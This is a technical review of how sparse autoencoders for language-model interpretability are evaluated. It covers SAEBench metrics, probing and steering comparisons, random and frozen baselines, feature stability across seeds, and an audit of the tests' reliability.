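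To measure how much of GPT-2 small these patterns could account for, Gao and colleagues replaced each latent's value with the value its pattern predicted, decoded the result and spliced it into the model. Sparser SAEs gave a lower language model loss in this test, even though a higher L0 lowers the loss when the real latent values are used. The extra latents of a high-L0 SAE therefore seem to carry information that the model uses but that simple patterns describe badly. Those latents may still be interpretable, because N2G can't express an abstract concept that appears in many different wordings.

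Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether Gated SAEs, which had a better trade-off curve, also had latents that were easier for people to interpret. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B, half from Gated SAEs and half from ordinary ones. The raters didn't know which type of SAE each latent came from. For each latent, they looked mainly at the strongest activations, wrote an explanation if they could find one, and marked the latent as interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0).

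The researchers compared pairs of latents from the same layer and site that the same person had rated. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), equivalent to about one latent in 15 going from "no" to "yes". The one-sided test gave p = 0.06, so the researchers concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable but couldn't say that they were better. At many sites, Gated SAEs halved L0 at the same loss recovered, which is a large gain on the trade-off curve, but the improvement in interpretability was small at best.

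### Detecting a known concept

Gao and colleagues based their sparse probing test on 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment. For each task, they fitted a classifier to every latent separately:

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wz + b)))

Here z is the latent's value before the activation function, and w and b are fitted numbers. The SAE's score on the task is the lowest cross-entropy that any single latent achieves. A low score means some latent tracks the concept closely, although the SAE's training never used the labels.

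Karvonen and colleagues use a version that takes less compute. They pick the k latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, train a classifier on those latents alone, and measure its accuracy on new examples. Their 35 tasks include recognizing professions in biographies and programming languages in code. Both groups found that latents did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream.

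Probing results follow the trade-off curve only loosely. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that probing scores improved and then worsened as the number of active latents rose, while fidelity kept improving. In SAEBench, among SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the best single-latent probes came from ReLU autoencoders with an L0 above 200, although ReLU was the design that recovered the least loss.

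### Removing an unwanted concept

A probe can succeed if one latent carries most of a concept, even when other latents also carry it. Removing the concept is harder because researchers have to find every latent that carries it, and those latents must not carry anything else that matters.

Karvonen and colleagues test this with spurious correlation removal (SCR). In one version, they train a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They find the latents that contribute most to recognizing gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on biographies where gender and profession are no longer linked. The score is

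SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

where each A is the accuracy on the balanced biographies. A_biased is the original classifier's accuracy, A_ablated is its accuracy without the gender latents, and A_ideal is that of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these were 60%, 80% and 95%, the SCR score would be 20/35, or 57%.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. The group trains a classifier for each profession, switches off the latents for one profession at a time, and subtracts the average drop in accuracy on the other professions from the drop on the targeted one. If switching off the "dentist" latents lowered the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the others' by 3 points on average, the difference would be 17 points.

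SAEBench also includes an unlearning test, which measures how well an SAE can be used to remove knowledge about dangerous biology from the language model. The test selects latents that fire often on biology papers but rarely on Wikipedia text, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. An SAE does well if this lowers the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology while keeping at least 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history and geography.

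Widening the dictionary raised loss recovered but lowered the SCR score for most designs. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched off between 5 and 500 latents instead of 20, so it probably isn't fully explained by 20 latents being a smaller share of a wider dictionary. They suspect that feature splitting spreads each concept over more latents as the dictionary grows. SCR scores were highest at moderate L0, while scores on the closely related TPP test were highest at L0 above 400.

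### Editing a single attribute

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether latents can change one fact about something without changing others. For example, researchers might try to make the model treat Paris as a Japanese city while it still says that people there speak French. The SAEBench version works as follows:

1. Encode the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE.
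2. Train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
3. Decode the edited latents and put the result back into the model at the "Paris" token.
4. Measure how often the country changes (the cause score) and how often the other attributes stay the same (the isolation score).
5. Average the two scores.

Copying every latent would give a high cause score but poor isolation, since Paris would take on Tokyo's language as well as its country. Copying none would do the reverse. To score well on both, an SAE needs separate latents for country and language. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a supervised method that learns its own directions. It scored 0.87, which serves as a practical upper limit.

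In an SAEBench update, Karvonen and colleagues report that RAVEL scores generally rise with L0, as loss recovered does. When they added the SAE's original reconstruction error back after changing the latents, the score often fell by about 0.02, perhaps because the error still carried some of the old attribute.

### Measuring how widely an ablation spreads

Ablation sparsity, which Gao and colleagues introduced, needs no labeled concepts. It assumes that if a language model's computations are sparse, a real feature should affect only a few of its predictions. The researchers switch off one latent at one token and record the change in the model's score for every vocabulary entry, at that token and later ones, 16 positions in all. At each position they subtract the median change, because shifting every score equally doesn't affect the probabilities. If v is the resulting list of N numbers, they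 compute

spread = (‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂)² / N

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. For v = (3, 0, 0, 0), the spread is (3/3)²/4 = 25%, and for v = (3, 3, 3, 3), it is (12/6)²/4 = 100%. A lower value means that the effect falls on fewer predictions.

The spread was 10 to 14% for SAE latents in GPT-2 small and about 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream, close to the 64% expected of random numbers. A spread of 10% still covers thousands of vocabulary entries at each position, so the latents' effects are concentrated only in comparison with those of single coordinates.

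Raising L0 made token-pattern explanations worse but improved both probe loss and ablation sparsity. These trends no longer held as L0 approached the model's number of dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. With 512 active latents, probing and ablation sparsity both got worse, while token patterns became easy to find for a small dictionary because a latent that fires almost everywhere is trivial to describe. Widening the dictionary generally improved all of the group's measures, so width was a better guide to quality than L0 in these tests.

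### Where SAEBench departs from the curve

SAEBench applies eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs: loss recovered at a given L0, automated interpretation, sparse probing, absorption, unlearning, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs on one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each design with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for every SAE, which makes the designs easier to compare than in most earlier work.

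At L0 values below 100, the designs ranked clearly on loss recovered. BatchTopK was best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training) and ReLU. The table shows how this compares with other metrics for the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, in the L0 range that researchers usually use:

| Metric | Leading design | Effect of raising L0 |
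|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK | Improves |
| Sparse probing | Matryoshka, or close to it | Often best at moderate L0 |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | Improves |
| SCR | Matryoshka | Often best at moderate L0 |
| TPP | Matryoshka | Improves, with the best scores above 400 |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | Improves, with the best scores above 400 |

Matryoshka ranked fifth of seven by loss recovered. The rankings also conflicted for p-annealing, which consistently had less absorption than Gated but recovered less loss. They matched for ReLU, since every other design recovered more loss and also beat it on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP.

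The curve therefore seems more useful for identifying a poor design than for ranking good ones. Karvonen and colleagues call it "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. The evidence that it isn't sufficient is strong. Calling it necessary is reasonable if that means researchers should always check fidelity, because an SAE that loses most of the activation can't explain much of the model. But the ReLU autoencoders' success at single-latent probing shows that the most useful SAE doesn't have to have one of the best curves.

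The group recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between the tasks, somewhat below the value of about 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* favored for similar models. It advises against combining the metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and could hide the trade-offs. For new methods, it recommends comparing several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, since many of the metrics depend strongly on sparsity and two SAEs could score differently because of sparsity alone.

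Matryoshka's lead also depends on the language model. On Pythia-160M, its advantage on SCR disappeared. The researchers suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work well.

An early SAEBench result shows how dead latents can distort these comparisons. In the first version, from December 2024, ReLU autoencoders had less absorption than other designs. After the researchers adopted a newer method for training them, ReLU autoencoders had the most. The researchers inspected the earlier autoencoders and concluded that a high share of dead latents had probably made absorption look low. This is plausible, because a latent that never fires can't absorb part of the feature another latent represents, and narrower dictionaries generally show less absorption. The later version of the test also counts partial absorption, so the change in metric may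 explain some of the reversal.

### Sparse probes against ordinary classifiers

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, so even the best of them could be worse than a simpler method that doesn't use an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks range from recognizing a basketball player's name to deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page.

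The experiments mainly used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each dataset, the SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, which took the whole activation as input, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

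The group scored each classifier by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

To imitate someone who has to choose a method in advance, the researchers selected whichever method did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. If SAE probes are useful, including them should raise the test score. Picking the best SAE probe by its test score would have been unfair, because with enough attempts some probe would win by luck.

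With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. An extra option can do harm because the probe that scores best on the validation data may do worse than another on the test data.

The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts might be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They tried four:

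- With scarce data, they trained on as few as two examples.
- With unbalanced classes, positive examples made up anywhere from 5 to 95% of the data.
- With noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- With shifted data, they tested on a different kind of text, such as a translation.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first three conditions and often did worse than logistic regression on shifted data. They can do worse there because a latent may represent something narrower than its label suggests. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

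The choice of baseline changed the results considerably. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes this access to the whole text but limited the other methods to the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. They then added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

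score = Σ aₜ (v · xₜ), with weights aₜ proportional to e^(q · xₜ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and q and v are learned vectors. With this baseline available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern in which promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

Higher-L0 SAEs made better probes, while width mattered little. The group also compared eight SAE designs from the preceding two years. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. They had improved reconstruction at a given L0, so this is further evidence that such improvements don't reliably lead to better probes.

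A negative probing result isn't necessarily evidence that an SAE has the wrong features, because the experiment tests both whether SAEs find the right concepts and whether classifiers built from a few such concepts generalize better. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage over ordinary linear probes.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

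*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler ways of controlling a language model. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept was supposed to have a latent.

To steer the model, they added a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the instruction therefore scores zero overall. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and reported scores on the other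 half.

They also tested how well each method detects the concepts in text. The table gives averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the group's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
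| SAE, latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. Its direction for a concept is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. With 144 examples per concept, it beat SAEs at both detection and steering. ReFT-r1 also learns one direction per concept, but trains it for both tasks together.

The last two rows suggest that poor labels caused much of the SAEs' trouble with detection. Using the other methods' training examples to choose the latent raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But choosing a better detector didn't improve steering, so a latent that detects a concept well may still have a direction that doesn't produce it.

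Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench's evaluation of SAEs was unfair. They used a supervised procedure to select and label latents, and report steering performance close to that of LoRA. They also found evidence that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering, contrary to earlier work. If this is confirmed, someone who wants an SAE for steering can accept a higher L0 to get better fidelity.

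Their result makes it harder to blame the SAE directions themselves for the low scores in AxBench. It is less clear that SAEs are the practical choice, because the procedure needs supervision, which loses one of the main advantages of an SAE, and because prompting scored well above LoRA in AxBench.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team also tested SAEs on a practical safety problem. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work, these unfamiliar prompts used new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The team hoped a probe on a few latents would be less likely to rely on incidental details of the old jailbreaks.

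The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect and took little compute to run. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though Google still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. The linear probes left little room for any other method to do better on this task. The result can show that SAEs weren't needed for this problem, but a harder problem would better test whether they can ever help.

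### Discovering unknown concepts

Each of these comparisons starts with a concept that researchers can already name and illustrate with examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, argue that SAEs are better suited to finding unknown concepts. A method trained on labeled examples of a concept tends to beat one that never saw the labels, but it can't find a concept that nobody thought to label, whereas an SAE might.

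The evidence offered for this distinction is that it separates the published failures from the successes. Most of the disappointing results concern detecting or steering known concepts, while the encouraging ones concern finding something new, such as hypotheses about what distinguishes two collections of text. The distinction was drawn after the results were known, so its fit with them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

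Two findings by Kantamneni and colleagues give the argument some independent support. In a standard dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, they noticed a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label on 25% of them. On these disputed sentences, the single latent matched the new judgments considerably better than a logistic regression trained on the original labels, plausibly because the regression had learned some of the labeling errors, while the SAE was trained without the labels.

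In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the most informative latents included one that fired mainly on punctuation. This led the researchers to find that the AI texts were more likely to end with a period and the human texts with a space. A classifier could therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything about how AI writing differs from human writing.

However, the group later reached both conclusions without an SAE. Logistic regression also picked out the ungrammatical sentences with wrong labels, and when they ran the human-or-AI classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE may still have made these problems easier to notice.

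Kantamneni and colleagues still see two advantages. Public websites already provide descriptions and examples for many latents, so researchers can inspect them without much extra work. An ordinary classifier also combines everything useful for the task into one direction, while an SAE can separate that direction into several independent parts. The second advantage depends on the latents being the right parts, which absorption and feature mixing make doubtful.

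An SAE can also help discover an unknown concept only if its dictionary contains that concept. In the synthetic experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, most designs found few features beyond the most common ones. Researchers have probably overlooked more rare concepts than common ones, so an SAE may be least reliable for the most valuable discoveries.

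## How reliable the usefulness tests are

The usefulness tests are evidence against the trade-off curve only if they are sound. One way to check this is to score SAEs that should fail them.

### SAEs with random parts

If a test measures what an SAE has learned, an SAE that can learn very little should score badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tries this by training SAEs with one part held at or near random values:

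- In the Frozen Decoder, every latent's direction stays random, and training adjusts only the rest of the SAE.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder's directions stay random, so it is largely chance which texts activate a latent. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the latents' directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

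The SAEs had 73,728 latents and reconstructed the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
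| Frozen Encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the paper's headline figures, the baselines score 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The baseline probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the baseline editing score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so no single baseline achieved both of these scores.

The researchers compared trained SAEs with baselines 30 times, covering two SAE designs and three layers in two language models. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three runs of each SAE, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that there is no difference. Some editing comparisons also had little chance of finding a difference. At layer 19, for example, the trained SAE scored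 0.51 and the baselines about 0.49, all close to the score of about 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this residual stream have an average similarity of about 0.02. The paper calculates that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent can capture a lot of information about a feature without matching it that closely.

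Probing does not test the Frozen Decoder's random directions, because a probe reads only the latent values, which come from a fully trained encoder. The Frozen Encoder is a stricter check on probing because its latent values come from a random encoder. It scored 0.638, where guessing gives 0.5, so it kept about three-fifths of the trained SAE's lead over guessing. The researchers suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Automated interpretation scores did differ between the random and trained encoders. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90.

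Entirely random directions explained 57% of the variance, so an SAE that explains 60% is only slightly better than one that learned no directions.

The paper's synthetic data show the same weakness in variance explained, even when no features are rare. In one version, all 3,200 features were equally common and the SAE had the correct width and L0. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but matched only three features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of all the features. These data place 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, where random directions overlap almost five times as much as in Gemma-2-2B, so the failure may be less severe in language models. The researchers doubt that TopK's success carries over to language models, because its frozen versions also came close to the trained one on real activations.

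### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, versions from before training, and versions with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they replaced every token's input vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

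A second language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text had activated the latent. For Pythia-6.9B, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained one, and barely better than chance for the noise control. Variance explained was also often similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered is meaningless for the random models because they predict text very badly with or without an SAE.

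An untrained model has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on which token it received. A latent that fires only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe accurately, and the high scores may largely reflect latents like this. The test measures whether a latent is easy to describe, so a high score doesn't show that the model learned anything from training.

To look for more abstract latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

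entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the latent's activity that falls on one token in the vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if the latent fires on a single token and ln 8, or about 2.1, if it fires equally on eight. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models and was generally lower in the random ones. It separates trained from random models better than the interpretability score does, but high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstract concepts, because the noise control had high entropy too.

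Other experiments had found a clearer difference between trained and random transformers. Bricken and colleagues reported that automated interpretation distinguished the two in a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in small models such as Pythia-70M. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained transformers than from random ones, and suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts in chess aren't necessarily rare. The problem therefore seems worst for large language models, where researchers depend most on automated descriptions.

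### Different latents from the same data

If SAEs find the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

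Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. L1-trained ReLU autoencoders shared more latents than TopK autoencoders, although TopK usually has the better trade-off curve.

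Some of the latents that didn't recur were easy to interpret. One fired on definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91, but the latent paired with it in the other SAE fired on punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

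*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a less pessimistic explanation. The latents that change may describe the same few dimensions in different ways. Suppose one SAE has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The latents in each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no latent in the first set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so by Paulo and Belrose's rule the two SAEs have no latents in common.

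The paper demonstrates this with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which lie in a single plane. When the researchers retrained the SAE, latents for the other 80 reappeared almost every time, but those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, other work found that the spaces spanned by SAE latents are similar even across language models, and that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction.

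These replies are stronger support for the dictionary as a whole than for its individual latents. A researcher who labels or switches off one latent relies on that particular direction, which another training run might not produce.

Loss recovered is a poor indicator of this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared BatchTopK autoencoders trained on 5 million and 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. Both smaller runs scored fairly close to the largest on loss recovered and single-latent probing. But only 2% of the latents from the 5-million run strictly matched latents from the 500-million run, compared with 29% for the 50-million run.

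### Running the same test twice

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of SAEBench. He first ran six of its tests five times each on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he calculated how large a difference between two SAEs must be before a single run of each can distinguish them at 95% confidence:

minimum reliable difference = 3.93 × s

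The table shows some of the results. SCR and TPP are the tests that remove a concept by switching off latents:

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
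| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

By this standard, one run of each would not have been enough to tell the trained SAE from the Frozen Decoder on single-latent probing, where they differed by 0.029. TPP with 10 latents is even less reliable, because the formula gives a minimum reliable difference of about 0.039, which is larger than the mean score of 0.025.

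### Scores during training and against known features

Chanin also scored four SAEs repeatedly while they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Most scores improved, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test switched off 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents. Chanin takes these drops as a sign that the tests respond to something other than quality. The drops aren't conclusive on their own, because longer training might make latents worse in some respect, such as absorption.

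The comparison with known features is stronger evidence. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's artificial data, built synthetic versions of three tests, and checked whether they ranked the SAEs in the same order as the true quality of their latent directions. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order:

| Test | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features (1 or 16 latents) | +0.70 | +0.49 |
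| Probing for combinations of features (1 or 16) | +0.48 | +0.87 |
| TPP (10 or 500) | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500) | +0.65 | −0.64 |

At its standard setting of 10 latents, TPP barely correlated with the quality of the directions. The correlation was higher, at +0.42, when the test used features so rare that these narrow SAEs would not be expected to learn them.

SCR did reasonably well with 10 latents, but it failed another check. Chanin built an oracle, an SAE that contains the 4,096 most common true features and always gives them the right values. SCR scored it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A likely reason is that the oracle represents the unwanted concept with only one or two latents, so most of the 10 latents the test switches off carry other information. An SAE that spreads the concept over 10 latents would lose less of that information.

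Chanin recommends using neither SCR nor TPP. The evidence against SCR at its standard setting is weaker than the evidence against TPP, but SCR is still a poor guide to progress because it can rank a perfect SAE below a third of imperfect ones. Matryoshka autoencoders led on both tests in SAEBench, so those two results are now weak evidence of their quality. Their lead in editing and their low absorption rate remain more credible, though the audit didn't cover absorption.

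### Separating similar SAEs

The most reliable usefulness test in the audit was probing on 113 datasets, which SAEBench adopted from Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin attributes its reliability to the large number of datasets and a better way of fitting the probes. But the evidence that the test tracks true features is indirect, because the synthetic experiment used artificial probing tasks instead of the 113 datasets.

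Even this test did not always distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in how many smaller nested dictionaries each training step used, from one to four. He trained each variant with three seeds and compared the differences between variants with the variation between seeds and during training. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the variants: squared error, variance explained, the cosine similarity of the reconstruction, the share of latents that were alive, the editing test, and 113-dataset probing with one latent and with five. When the 113-dataset test used 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each training seed.

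The language model's loss with the reconstruction in place did not meet Chanin's threshold either. Loss recovered may therefore not show which of several similar SAEs is better, even if it is a valid measure.

### Repeatability and validity

In the audit, no usefulness test separated SAEs as cleanly as squared error, although researchers developed these tests because they distrusted reconstruction. For the four SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens, Chanin divided the spread between their average scores by the typical fluctuation within a training run. This ratio was 14.2 for squared error and 8.4 for the language model's loss, which are both reconstruction measures, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for 113-dataset probing and 1.8 for automated interpretation.

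A repeatable measure gives the same answer each time, but it is valid only if that answer reflects what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a researcher wants to choose the Matryoshka variant whose latents best represent concepts. Squared error ranks the variants in the same order with every seed, from one nested dictionary (best) to four (worst). This is expected, because each nested dictionary adds a demand that competes with accurate reconstruction by the full dictionary. Probing with five latents on 113 datasets also favors the same variant with every seed, but that variant has two nested dictionaries. Both measures are repeatable here, but they disagree, so at most one of them identifies the variant the researcher wants.

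Squared error is steadier than the usefulness tests because it averages over every number in every activation and the SAE's training minimizes it directly. A probing score depends on a few chosen latents and a limited set of labeled examples, and automated interpretation also depends on another language model's output. Squared error's steadiness doesn't make it a better measure of whether latents match features, but it remains useful for checking that an SAE trained properly.

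### Why random baselines probe well

Chanin found that SAEs whose directions better match the true ones tend to score higher on probing, but the Frozen Decoder has random directions and scores almost as well on probing as a trained SAE. Both results can hold because a probe never uses the decoder. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents. The SAE's probing score across 113 datasets stayed at 0.881 and its automated interpretation score at 0.790, while its editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

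Ordinary training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, so latents that fire on the right inputs tend to have the right decoder directions too. Probing can then measure those directions indirectly. Freezing or shuffling the decoder breaks this link, so a high probing score isn't evidence of good directions for an SAE with an unusual decoder.

A test can also rank SAEs correctly even if most of each score requires no learning. When Chanin replaced the whole SAE with a random one at the same L0, the score on the 113-dataset test fell only from 0.881 to 0.745. That leaves only the range above 0.745 for differences between trained SAEs. Scores on the synthetic version also bunch near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

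*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* scored the Frozen Encoder on SAEBench's original probing test, so we still don't know how much of that score it would keep on 113 datasets.

### Comparing two SAEs in practice

The two papers together suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose tests that match the intended use. Probing on many datasets suits an SAE for detecting concepts, while one for editing or steering needs a test that uses the decoder.
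2. Train the three frozen baselines on the same data with the same settings, and report the SAE's lead over them on each test.
3. Train each SAE with at least three seeds.
4. Run each test several times and ignore differences below the minimum reliable difference.

The standard deviations varied by up to a factor of about two among the four public SAEs that Chanin tested, so it is safer to recalculate s for the SAEs being compared. Averaging several test runs lowers the threshold. With three runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 2.3 × s. His text gives 1.6 × s, but that multiplier applies only if the true standard deviation is known.

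For example, suppose a new design beats an old one by 0.012 on single-latent probing with five datasets. The threshold for one run of each is 0.035, so the result is inconclusive. The same lead with five latents on 113 datasets would exceed that test's threshold of 0.008, so noise in the test would be an unlikely explanation. But if the new design's scores varied by 0.02 between training seeds, the lead could still come from a lucky seed.

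*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports roughly 12 hours per training run. Training an SAE and its three baselines with three seeds each takes 12 runs, or about 144 hours on one GPU. A group that can train each design only once can still detect large differences, but it has little basis for claiming a gain of a percentage point.
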